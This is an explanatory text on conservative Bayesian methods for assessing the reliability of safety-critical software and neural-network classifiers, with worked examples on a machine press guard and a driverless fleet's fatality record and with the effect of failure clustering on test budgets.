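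The cap falls quickly as the period gets longer, and for a given period only a smaller ε would raise it. For a year of 5,000 entries the cap is about 0.61, so the assessor can't promise even a two-in-three chance of a year without a miss.

Setting $t = 1$ turns the prediction into a claim about the expected pfd. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a system's pfd is at most 0.0005.

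| Successes observed | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 |

A single success reduces the worst-case expected pfd by more than two thirds. Before the first demand, the worst prior puts the doubtful 1% at a pfd of 1, meaning the system always fails, and one success rules that out. As successes accumulate, the worst-case pfd for that 1% falls towards 0.0005. The expected pfd also approaches 0.0005 but never falls below it.

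Some confidence that the system is fault-free removes this floor. If the expert's 99% includes a 50% chance that it is, the worst-case expected pfd after 1,000 successes is 0.00019. Even a 10% chance brings it below 0.0005 after 100 successes. For a neural network, the assessor would more often have to use a second, smaller bound instead, which lowers the floor to that bound but doesn't remove it.

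### Why a uniform prior is optimistic

An assessor who doesn't know what the pfd would be if the program were faulty might choose a uniform prior for that case. Strigini and Povyakalo show that this prior is less cautious than its expected pfd of 0.5 suggests.

If the assessor who is 50% sure that the program is fault-free adopts a uniform prior for the other 50%, ten successes raise confidence in fault-freeness to 92%. After 1,000 successes, the predicted chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs is 0.05%, compared with 17.2% in the worst case allowed by the assessor's stated belief.

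The uniform prior is optimistic because it assigns only a thousandth of the doubt to pfds below 0.001. Nearly all the rest falls on programs so unreliable that they would soon have failed, so failure-free operation quickly removes it. The most dangerous value in the earlier table, 0.00088, lies in the small range below 0.001.

Salako and Muhammad measured the effect of the prior's shape alone. Their assessor wants about a 99% chance that the next 46 demands succeed. With a uniform prior over all pfds, the software first needs 4,602 successes. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to pfds up to $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$. For the worst prior with the same three probabilities, the software needs 46,861 successes. The tenfold increase comes entirely from dropping the uniform prior's assumptions about how probability is spread within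 each interval.

Strigini and Povyakalo still advise assessors to use a particular complete prior if they have strong reasons for it. The worst case then shows how much of the predicted reliability depends on those reasons being right.

### A separate worst case for each claim

The prior that is worst for future reliability can be far too favourable for a claim of fault-freeness. With θ = 0.5 and 1,000 successes, it puts half the belief at a failure probability of zero and half at 0.00088, which gives a 70.7% probability of fault-freeness after those successes. That figure is not conservative, though an assessor might report it as such.

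But the assessor's only belief was a 50% chance that the program was fault-free. The other 50% of the probability could lie on a pfd so close to zero that even a faulty program would almost certainly pass 1,000 demands. The record would then be about equally likely with or without a fault, so confidence in fault-freeness would stay at about 50%. A faulty program with a pfd that close to zero would also be very unlikely to fail in the next 1,000 demands, so this is not the worst case for future reliability.

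The worst-case prior also depends on the number of future demands. With $t = 10{,}000$ instead of 1,000, the worst pfd for a faulty program falls from 0.00088 to about 0.0003.

Reusing the worst-case expected pfd, rather than the prior behind it, can instead make predictions too pessimistic. Bishop and colleagues warn against calculating the chance of $t$ further successes by raising one minus this pfd to the power $t$. After 1,000 successes and with a 50% prior chance of fault-freeness, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.00028. The shortcut gives a 6% chance that the next 10,000 demands succeed, while the correct worst case is 60%. The shortcut's figure is lower because it assumes the program certainly has a pfd of 0.00028, when the program may well be fault-free. This error is on the safe side, but an assessor who relied on the shortcut could reject a system that the evidence supports.

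### Combining several statements

An assessor who can justify more than one statement about the pfd needs a more general calculation. Salako and Muhammad divide the range of possible pfds at the points $0 = b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_m = 1$, and the assessor gives a probability $\pi_i$ to the interval from $b_{i-1}$ to $b_i$. For a record without failures, a single pfd, $q^*$, determines the whole worst-case prior for future reliability. Each interval's probability goes to the point in that interval nearest to $q^*$. If $q^*$ lies in interval $j$, the probability of every lower interval is at its upper end, the probability of every higher interval is at its lower end, and $\pi_j$ is at $q^*$ itself. The worst-case reliability is then

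$$R^* = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\pi_i(1-b_i)^{n+t} + \pi_j(1-q^*)^{n+t} + \sum_{i>j}\pi_i(1-b_{i-1})^{n+t}}{\sum_{i<j}\pi_i(1-b_i)^{n} + \pi_j(1-q^*)^{n} + \sum_{i>j}\pi_i(1-b_{i-1})^{n}}$$

and $q^*$ has to satisfy

$$R^* = \left(1+\frac{t}{n}\right)(1-q^*)^t$$

The second equation is the condition found earlier for a single faulty value. The assessor includes fault-freeness by adding its probability at a pfd of exactly zero.

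Each equation needs the answer to the other, so Salako and Muhammad solve them by repeated approximation. With no failures, their algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess a value for $R$ that is above zero and no greater than one.
2. Calculate $q = 1 - \left(\frac{nR}{n+t}\right)^{1/t}$.
3. Put each interval's probability at the point nearest to $q$.
4. Calculate the reliability that this prior gives, use it as the new $R$, and repeat from step 2 until it stops changing.

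The method works because a prior predicts a reliability below $R$ exactly when the average of $(1-\text{pfd})^n\left[(1-\text{pfd})^t - R\right]$ over that prior is negative. Each interval's contribution to this average is smallest at the point nearest to $q$. Every round after the first therefore either finds a worse prior or shows that there isn't one. Salako and Muhammad report that the calculation converged quickly in all the cases they checked, but they have not yet proved convergence for a broader class of claims and beliefs.

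Suppose the assessor of the press guard is 90% confident that its pfd is at most 0.0001 and 99% confident that it is at most 0.001. The intervals then have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The guard has handled 200 entries without a miss, and the assessor wants a prediction for the next 200.

| Round | $R$ at the start | $q$ | Position of the 90%, 9% and 1% | New $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0069 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0069 | 0.9659 |
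| 2 | 0.9659 | 0.0036 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0036 | 0.9653 |
| 3 | 0.9653 | 0.0036 | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0036 | 0.9653 |

With only the first statement, the worst-case probability of no miss in the next 200 entries would be 0.954. Adding the second statement reduces the highest possible chance of a miss from 4.6% to 3.5%. It helps because the most dangerous pfd after such a short record is about 0.004, and the second statement limits the probability of a pfd above 0.001 to 1%.

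After 1,000 successes, the same statement changes the prediction for the next 1,000 entries by less than 0.0001. The most dangerous pfd has fallen to about 0.0008 by then, and the second statement still allows 9% of the assessor's belief to sit there. To improve this prediction, the assessor would need evidence that the guard's pfd is unlikely to lie between 0.0001 and 0.001.

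## Plan the number of tests and recompute after a failure

If the press guard's assessor starts with 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001, 830 entries without a failure would give the assessor 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001. Before booking the test, the assessor should work out how likely the guard is to pass it.

| Guard's true pfd | Chance of 830 entries without a miss |
|---|---|
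| 0.0001 | 92% |
| 0.0005 | 66% |
| Just above 0.001 | 44% |

A guard with a pfd of 0.0005 is twice as good as the requirement but fails this test one time in three, and a guard that narrowly breaks the requirement passes almost half the time. The test is weak on its own, and most of the 95% confidence comes from the prior. A regulator who distrusts the prior could insist on the classical test of 2,995 entries, which the last guard in the table would pass one time in twenty.

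Even a good guard may miss somebody during the test, so the plan has to cover misses. Before the first entry, the assessor should write down what counts as a miss, the prior beliefs, the claim, the target confidence and the number of entries required after each possible number of misses. This should be done in advance because, once a miss has happened, the manufacturer has an incentive to call it unrepresentative.

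A classical test also needs a fixed number of permitted failures. For 95% confidence in the bound of 0.001, it takes 2,995 entries if the plan permits no misses and about 4,740 if it permits one. If an assessor plans the shorter test, sees one miss and then switches to the longer one, a guard with a pfd of 0.001 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Posterior confidence depends only on the prior, the number of demands and the number of failures, so a Bayesian assessor can extend a test without this problem as long as the prior stays the same.

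### How a failure moves the worst-case prior

With $k$ failures in $n$ demands, the likelihood is $\text{pfd}^k(1-\text{pfd})^{n-k}$. If there has been at least one failure, the likelihood is zero at a pfd of zero, rises to a peak at the observed failure rate, $k/n$, and then falls. The good guard least likely to produce the data may therefore be the one with the lowest pfd, rather than the one with the highest, as it was after a clean record.

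The assessor therefore has to state a lowest possible pfd, $p_l$. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with this lower limit, the prior giving the lowest confidence in the required bound still has only two points. The positions of these points depend on the observed failure rate.

| Observed rate $k/n$ | Position of the θ | Position of the remaining 1 − θ |
|---|---|---|
| At most $p_l$ | ε | Just above $p_{req}$ |
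| Between $p_l$ and ε | $p_l$ or ε, whichever makes the record less likely | Just above $p_{req}$ |
| Between ε and $p_{req}$ | $p_l$ | Just above $p_{req}$ |
| Above $p_{req}$ | $p_l$ | $k/n$ |

If $x_1$ is the position of the θ and the observed rate is no higher than the bound, the number of demands needed for confidence $c$ is

$$n = k + \frac{k\ln\dfrac{p_{req}}{x_1} + \ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-x_1}{1-p_{req}}}$$

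Suppose the assessor is sure that the guard will miss at least one entry in a million, if only because cameras break. The guard handles 830 entries correctly, then misses the next. The worst-case confidence drops from 95% to 2%, because the worst prior now puts the 90% at a pfd of one in a million, which would make a miss in so short a record very unlikely.

The same formula gives the schedule for the test plan.

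| Misses so far | Entries needed for 95% confidence | Time at twenty entries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 7,660 | Just over a year |
| 2 | 14,570 | 2 years |

Each miss after the first adds about 6,900 entries to the test. A guard with a pfd of 0.0001 misses somebody about once in 10,000 entries, so it will eventually complete the required number. A guard with a pfd of 0.0005 misses somebody about once in 2,000. After an early miss, it has only about a 3% chance of reaching 7,660 entries without another, and the test will probably never give 95% confidence in it, even though it meets the requirement. A sensible plan sets a number of misses, perhaps two, at which the test ends and the guard goes back to its developers.

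### The record of a driverless fleet

In the self-driving example in Zhao and colleagues' study, the CBI budget for matching human drivers is 69 million fatality-free miles with θ = 0.9 and 476 million with θ = 0.1. The classical budget of 275 million miles, from the widely cited RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), lies between these.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The calculation would be possible for few other fleets, because it needs the miles driven as $n$. American companies have to report crashes but not miles, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

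The number of deaths is harder to establish. Waymo's comparison with human drivers combines deaths with serious injuries. By August 2025, Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot incidents, had listed one death, in a San Francisco collision that January. The total is therefore at least one, which greatly affects the result.

| Method | Confidence after 271.3 million miles with no deaths | With one death |
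|---|---|---|
| Classical | 94.8% | 79% |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 99.4% | 0.002% |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 67% | Practically zero |

With one death, the classical method would need about 435 million miles for 95% confidence, and CBI with θ = 0.9 would need about 1.56 billion. These figures use the study's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and its floor of $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile.

The 0.002% does not estimate how safe the cars are. One death in 271 million miles is fewer than the three expected from human drivers at the national rate. But a car a hundred times safer than human drivers would have only a 3% chance of a death in that distance, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the company met its goal. The floor causes most of the remaining drop in confidence. If every car that met the goal were known to have a rate exactly at the goal, the confidence would be 63%.

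The comparison is also rough for reasons unrelated to the prior. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, whereas the human rate covers the whole country. The two rates also count miles differently. When two human drivers collide and somebody dies, the national rate includes one death and the miles of both cars. If one of the cars belongs to Waymo, the fleet's rate includes the whole death but only the fleet's own miles. Waymo warns of this mismatch for crash rates and calculates that American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average.

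Conclusions can be firmer when the events are more frequent. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers in the same areas would have had 58. Suppose an assessor had been 90% confident beforehand that the rate of such crashes was a hundred times lower than the human rate, and took $10^{-12}$ per mile as the lowest possible rate. Even after the three crashes, the worst-case confidence that the fleet does better than human drivers would be above 99.99%. This result gives little information about deaths alone, but a company can test the claim over a realistic number of miles.

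### One death, 43 deaths and the lowest possible rate

Zhao and colleagues work through two examples in which the fleet has already had deaths. In the short-term example, the fleet has had one death and the company wants to claim a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. In the long-term example, the fleet has had 43 deaths and the company wants to claim at most 8.72 per billion miles, which is 20% below the human drivers' rate. The table shows how many billions of miles are needed for 95% confidence in each claim.

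| Method | One death | 43 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.243 | 4.97 |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 | 6.40 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.948 | 6.33 |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 3.88 | 78.9 |

The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, favours values near zero and one. The figures in the classical row are not comparable with the others, although the study presents them as if they were. They match a formula for showing something easier, that a fleet with the observed death rate is safer than human drivers. For the stated bound of 4.12 per billion, an exact classical test with one death needs about 1.15 billion miles, the same as the uniform prior.

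The last figure in the table means that a fleet with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles, a death rate one-twentieth that of human drivers, would only just justify 95% confidence that it is 20% safer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference is in the interest of public safety, because CBI avoids the optimistic assumptions hidden in a standard prior.

Part of the difference comes from the floor, the lowest rate assumed to be possible. With one death, the requirement is 3.88 billion miles if the floor is $10^{-15}$ and about 2.2 billion if it is $10^{-12}$. Each tenfold increase in the floor reduces the requirement by about 560 million miles, twice the distance Waymo's fleet has covered.

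Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the floor from historical statistics on accidents that perfect software couldn't prevent. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to the Waymo page. At that annual mileage, a floor of $10^{-15}$ deaths per mile means about one death every 300 years, and a floor of $10^{-12}$ means about three a year. If unavoidable mechanical failures in otherwise perfect cars would kill at least three Americans a year, the higher floor is justified.

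The floor explains less of the 43-death figure. The company would need about 22 billion miles even if a car that met the goal had a rate of exactly ε. The worst prior gives no probability to rates between the goal and the required bound, but a fleet with 43 deaths very likely has a rate in that range. An assessor who expects a long record with dozens of deaths should state a belief about that range at the start.

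### Making up for a new failure

Suppose a company has driven some distance without a death and claims the strictest bound that this distance supports with 95% confidence. Somebody then dies, and the company finds no design fault, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more fatality-free miles the company needs to make the same claim again. Their equations give the following figures for θ = 0.9 and the floor of $10^{-15}$.

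| Miles before the death | Bound claimed, deaths per billion miles | Further miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 10.9 | 1.5 billion |
| 840 million | 1.0 | 14 billion |
| 18 billion | 0.15 | 66 billion |
| 98 billion | 0.117 | 9 billion |

As the clean record gets longer, the extra distance needed after a death first rises, because the company has a stricter claim to defend, and then falls sharply. A car that only just meets its goal of 0.109 deaths per billion miles has a death about once in 9.2 billion miles, so one death in 98 billion miles would not be surprising. For still longer records, the extra distance levels off at 9.2 billion miles, which is $1/\varepsilon$, whatever the values of θ and the target confidence.

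The early rise disappears if the claim stays fixed. With one miss, a press guard needs 7,660 entries in total to support the bound of 0.001, regardless of when the miss occurs. If the miss happens on entry 100, the guard needs 7,560 more entries. If the guard has already handled 7,659 entries without a miss, a miss on the next one leaves the worst-case confidence at 95%.

### A comparison with the uniform prior

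The tenfold gap that Salako and Muhammad found between CBI and a uniform prior, for a 99.01% chance that the next 46 demands succeed, applies to a record without failures. They also calculated the budgets after one or more failures. CBI again uses only three probabilities taken from the uniform prior:

$$\Pr(\text{pfd} \leq 10^{-6}) = 0.000001$$

$$\Pr(10^{-6} < \text{pfd} \leq 10^{-4}) = 0.000099$$

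$$\Pr(\text{pfd} > 10^{-4}) = 0.9999$$

The totals in the table include the failed demands.

| Failures | Uniform prior | CBI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 | 5.3 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 | 5.3 |

The ratio settles at a little over five, so the choice of prior still matters when the record is longer and includes more failures. These totals are poor guides to how many tests a real network would need, because the starting belief gives the software only one chance in 10,000 of having a pfd of at most $10^{-4}$, and a developer with any serious evidence would start with more confidence than that.

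The boundaries between the intervals also affect the total. If the upper boundary moves from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, with the probabilities still taken from the uniform prior, the total with no failures falls from 46,861 to 40,440, but the total with one failure rises from 52,320 to 62,567. An assessor who chose the boundary after seeing the results could pick the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

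The uniform prior also makes different claims appear to need the same amount of testing. With it, 4,602 successes support a 99% chance of surviving 46 demands, a 90% chance of surviving 500 and an 82% chance of surviving 1,000. Under CBI, these claims need 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882 successes respectively, because each has its own worst-case prior.

### When one failure puts the claim out of reach

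With three intervals, a single failure imposes a permanent limit on the predicted reliability. The worst prior puts the lowest interval's probability at a pfd of zero, and the failure eliminates it. However many successes follow, the prediction for the next $t$ demands can't rise above $(1-b_2)^t$, where $b_2$ is the upper end of the second interval. If the assessor needs a reliability of $R$, the claim is unattainable after any failure when

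$$b_2 > 1 - R^{1/t}$$

The threshold for the 46-demand claim is about 0.000216, so an assessor with a boundary at 0.0001 can recover from a failure, but one with a boundary at 0.0003 never can.

With only two intervals, the prediction after a failure is always zero, because the upper interval extends to a pfd of 1. A third interval lets the assessor state that the system may be imperfect but still good. If the assessor also gives some probability to the system being fault-free, they need one more interval, because the worst prior also puts the probability of the interval next to zero at a pfd of exactly zero.

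In another example, Salako and Muhammad consider the next 10,000 demands after a record with failures. The worst-case chance that all of them succeed can rise to 0.905 if the highest relevant boundary is 0.00001, but no higher than 0.000045 if that boundary is 0.001.

### Whether the results are too pessimistic for networks

Salako and Muhammad argue that CBI can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so a prediction of zero after one failure means that the stated evidence doesn't rule out a terrible system. Such a prediction may make the method look useless for neural networks, which do fail in operation, because it seems obvious that a guard that has missed one person in 100,000 entries will handle many of the next 1,000. Salako and Muhammad call this reaction "misguided". Zhao and colleagues likewise regard CBI's consistency with limited beliefs as its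 strength.

The reply is logically right, but an assessor who finds the worst-case prior absurd must know something that excludes it, and should include that knowledge in the prior beliefs. For a network, some of that knowledge is already in the objection. If every comparable classifier makes errors, the assessor has grounds for a floor well above zero. After one miss, the press guard needs about 14,560 entries for 95% confidence in the bound of 0.001 if the floor is $10^{-9}$. A floor of $10^{-6}$ reduces this to 7,660, and $10^{-5}$ to about 5,400.

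Such a floor is easier to defend for an image classifier than for nuclear protection software, which may have no faults. But it still needs evidence about the relevant kind of failure. For example, a benchmark on which every detector misses distant pedestrians doesn't show that every press guard will miss an arm at close range. A floor that is too high makes the result optimistic, and raising it after a miss would defeat the purpose of fixing the prior beforehand. If nobody can justify a useful floor, a single failure will often mean rejecting the network, even if it meets its requirement.

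### Restarting after a fix

After a test failure, testers can repair the fault and either start again from zero or keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety critical software*, that keeping the record is more conservative for a uniform prior. If the plan requires 4,602 successes and the software fails on demand 1,000, starting again would take 4,602 further demands. Keeping the record raises the total to 9,229, so 8,229 remain. Even if the failure comes on the last demand, 4,627 remain, slightly more than for a fresh start.

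The rule doesn't always hold for CBI. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, one failure raises the required total only from 46,861 demands to 52,320. If the software fails on demand 40,000, keeping the record leaves 12,320 more demands, while starting again requires 46,861. Keeping the record is stricter only if the failure occurs within the first 5,458 demands. A cautious plan could require whichever option is longer. For the press guard's confidence claim, keeping the record is always much stricter, since a miss during the first 830 entries leaves at least 6,830 more, compared with 830 after a restart.

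Neither option accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the system worse. This matters especially for neural networks because developers usually repair them by retraining, which can change the response to every input. The retrained network needs its own assessment, which explicitly states the assessor's beliefs about how it compares with the old one.

Developers who retrain throughout a test programme can at least forecast how often they will be interrupted. Zhao and colleagues applied eight software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the intervals between failures, to 528 occasions over 51 months when a human driver took over from a Waymo test car. The models' forecasts differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After adjusting the forecasts for their past errors, the researchers predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000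 miles to the next takeover. Such forecasts help a company schedule drivers and repairs. Zhao and colleagues reject them as evidence of safety, because the latest update could have made failures far more frequent, and the forecasts would not reflect the change until the next failure.

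## Check whether the outcomes of successive demands are independent

The test budgets for the press guard depend on the likelihood $(1-\text{pfd})^n$, which is correct only if demands are independent. Successive camera images usually aren't independent, and successive entries into the press may not be either.

### Why a network's failures cluster

A network usually gives similar answers to similar images, so a press guard that misses a grey glove in one frame will probably miss it in the next, which shows it in the same light and from the same viewpoint. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI, a public driving dataset. A detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers, loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs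 the laser light. A tracking program that assumes misses are independent, each with a 5% chance, calculates an 11% probability that the car is still there. A program that allows for persistent misses calculates 87.5%. Allowing for persistence notably improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tried.

Some causes of error do not persist from one frame to the next. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, treat errors due to rain as independent from frame to frame, but not errors due to the reflectance of a car's surface. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines objects that a detector misses in a single frame but finds in the frames around it. Such a miss does no harm at the press if the next frame arrives in time. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, likewise consider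 long gaps in detection a greater safety concern than scattered misses.

In Salay and colleagues' case study, a car drives towards a stopped vehicle. Its detector would have to miss the vehicle at least 14 times, in at most 55 frames, to interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. Their upper estimate of the miss rate in ordinary scenes is 6.7% per frame, so if misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is 0.0000115. They acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in a thousand is missed in every frame, the probability of 14 or more misses is at least 0.001, nearly ninety times higher.

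### Counting scenes instead of frames

Clustering also makes a test record look stronger than it is. Suppose 150 people reach into the press, each appears in 20 frames, and the guard recognises them in all 3,000 frames. As before, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and the required bound is 0.001.

| Unit counted | Successes | Worst-case confidence in the bound | Classical 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
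|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 3,000 | 99.3% | 0.001 |
| Entry | 150 | 91.2% | 0.02 |

The entries have barely raised the assessor's confidence above the initial 90%. The rest of the apparent gain comes from counting twenty views of the same arm as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) handles a similar problem, since its 6,019 frames come from only 150 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. To measure the uncertainty in their results, the researchers draw 150 scenes at random, with repeats allowed, and keep all the frames of each. They do this 2,000 times. This method doesn't work for a record with no failures, because every redrawn set would also have none and the uncertainty would appear to be zero. With such a record, the assessor has to count scenes rather than frames.

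Items in a group are sometimes only partly alike. If $N$ items come in groups of $m$, a standard formula gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than other items and 1 if they are identical. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) applies the formula to 176 simulated drone sequences, eight versions of each of 22 flight programs. The correlation is 0.68 for one measure of motion, which makes the 176 sequences equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and 0.83 for another, which makes them equivalent to about 26.

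An assessor can't estimate the correlation between a press guard's failures from a record with no failures, and so has to judge that correlation from other evidence. Entries can also cluster. At twenty entries a day, 150 entries take about a week, and if the same five people made them all, the guard may have encountered only five pairs of gloves.

### The Klotz model

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation. They use a model that Klotz published in 1973, which has two unknowns. One is the pfd, here written $x$, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The model keeps the overall chance of failure at $x$ on every demand, so the chance $q$ of a failure after a success has to satisfy

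$$x = x\lambda + (1-x)q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}$$

The system passes $n$ demands if it succeeds on the first and then never goes from success to failure:

$$L(x,\lambda;n) = (1-x)(1-q)^{n-1}$$

If λ equals $x$, so does $q$. A failure then doesn't affect the next demand, and the formula reduces to $(1-x)^n$. If λ is larger than $x$, dependence is positive and failures come in runs. If it is smaller, dependence is negative and failures tend to be isolated. The table shows how likely a guard with a pfd of 0.001 is to pass the classical test of 2,995 entries.

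| λ | Average run of failures | Chance of 2,995 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.98% |
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 5.00% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.9% |

Over time, all the guards with λ below 1 fail equally often, but a guard whose failures come in long runs has fewer runs, so a test is more likely to miss every run. With λ = 0.9, the 2,995 entries provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones.

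If λ = 1, the system either fails on every demand or never fails, and the pfd is the probability that it always fails. A single success rules that out, so a system with a pfd of 0.0001 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

### Confidence that rises and then falls

Salako and Zhao's theorem gives the lowest posterior confidence in a required bound after $n$ successes and no failures. The assessor supplies a complete prior density $f$ for the pfd, so the partial knowledge concerns only the dependence. The assessor expresses this knowledge as a probability $\phi_1$ that the dependence is negative and a probability $\phi_2$ that it is positive. The prior confidence in the bound must be at least $\phi_1$ and at most $1-\phi_2$, so that each side of the bound has enough probability for the worst-case prior to place the doubts about independence there.

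The worst-case prior places $\phi_2$ on a range $U$ of pfds above the bound, with λ = 1, so that unacceptable systems are as likely as possible to pass. It places $\phi_1$ on a range $D$ below the bound, with λ = 0, which makes acceptable systems slightly less likely to pass. Everywhere else, demands are independent. The confidence is then $1/(1+Q)$, where

$$Q = \frac{\int_{U}(1-x)f(x)\,dx + \int_{\text{rest above}}(1-x)^n f(x)\,dx}{\int_{D}\frac{(1-2x)^{n-1}}{(1-x)^{n-2}}f(x)\,dx + \int_{\text{rest below}}(1-x)^n f(x)\,dx}$$

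The theorem locates $U$ and $D$ where a change from independence to the extreme value of λ alters the likelihood most.

Salako and Zhao illustrate this with a bound of 0.0001 and three assessors whose priors are Beta(2, 20,000), Beta(1, 10,000) and Beta(0.1, 1,000). All three priors have a mean pfd of 0.0001, but they give 60%, 63% and 83% initial confidence in the bound. Each assessor has 5% doubt in each direction ($\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0.05$). In all three cases, conservative confidence starts close to the ordinary Bayesian result, rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. The two results stay close for longest with the most confident prior. For Beta(1, 10,000), the theorem gives approximately these figures.

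| Successes | Independence certain | 5% doubt in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 17% |

Only the doubt about positive dependence causes confidence to fall. After a million successes, an acceptable system remains plausible only if its pfd is around one in a million or lower, and the prior gives such values a probability of about 1%. The worst-case prior also gives 5% to systems that break the requirement but are almost certain to pass every test. After the successes, these bad systems are therefore about five times as probable as acceptable ones. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence in the bound falls to zero for any $\phi_2$ above zero and rises to certainty if $\phi_2$ is zero.

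Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect because such dependence hardly changes the chance of seeing no failures, as the first two rows of the Klotz table show. Testers might create negative dependence by scattering difficult demands among easy ones, so that successes quickly follow each failure.

### The same doubt with a partial prior

In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao replace the complete density with the prior confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε. If $\phi_2$ is no more than $1-\theta$, the worst-case confidence after $n$ successes is very nearly

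$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\phi_2)(1-p_{req})^n + \phi_2(1-p_{req})}$$

The last term in the denominator doesn't depend on $n$, so no amount of testing reduces it. For the press guard, with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001, the formula gives these levels of confidence in the bound of 0.001.

| Entries without a miss | $\phi_2 = 0$ | $\phi_2 = 1\%$ | $\phi_2 = 5\%$ |
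|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 91.6% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% | 87% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 38% | 11% |

With 1% doubt, the guard needs about 1,010 entries instead of 830 to reach 95%. With 5% doubt, no number of entries is enough. If $\phi_2$ reaches 10%, it accounts for all the assessor's doubt about the guard, and testing achieves practically nothing.

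The effect can be much larger for stricter claims. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, software has passed 100,000 tests and its engineering goal is $10^{-5}$. If independence is certain, the assessor can claim a pfd of at most 0.000047 with 99% confidence. With a 0.35% chance of positive dependence, the best claim at that confidence is a pfd of at most 0.1, about 2,000 times weaker.

Possible fault-freeness prevents the collapse. In their first paper, Salako and Zhao mention preliminary results in which some confidence in a pfd of zero brought the conservative and ordinary results much closer together, even after very many successes. The companion paper confirms that confidence then keeps rising towards

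$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-p_{req})\phi_2}$$

A fault-free system never fails, so its likelihood doesn't shrink as the record grows. If an assessor is 90% sure that the guard's simple backup is fault-free and has 5% doubt about positive dependence, confidence levels off at 94.7%. This argument rarely helps with an image classifier.

A few failures can also stop confidence from falling. If λ were 1, the record would contain only failures or only successes, so a record with both rules out λ = 1. In an example about self-driving vehicles, Salako and Zhao show that confidence can eventually approach certainty after some failures, although each further failure greatly increases the driving distance required, and consecutive failures increase it more. But confidence stays at zero if the failures are isolated and $\phi_2$ is at least θ, or if some are consecutive and $\phi_1$ is at least θ.

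### Is the fall a warning or an artefact?

Salako and Zhao treat the fall as a warning. A long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy or that the checker missed failures, and more successes of the same kind can't rule out either. The warning is sound for a press guard whose operational data come from the same five people over a year.

Confidence in the bound falls to zero, however, only if λ is taken to be exactly 1, and a guard with λ = 1 that has succeeded once will never fail again. More generally, positive dependence makes the chance of failure after a success smaller than the pfd. In the Klotz model, doubt about independence therefore hardly changes the worst-case future reliability after a clean record. Salako and Zhao suggest investigating whether other reliability measures are more robust than confidence in a bound, and future reliability appears to be. But the prediction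 holds only while conditions stay the same. If the guard succeeded because the summer was bright, its record is weak evidence of how it will perform in November.

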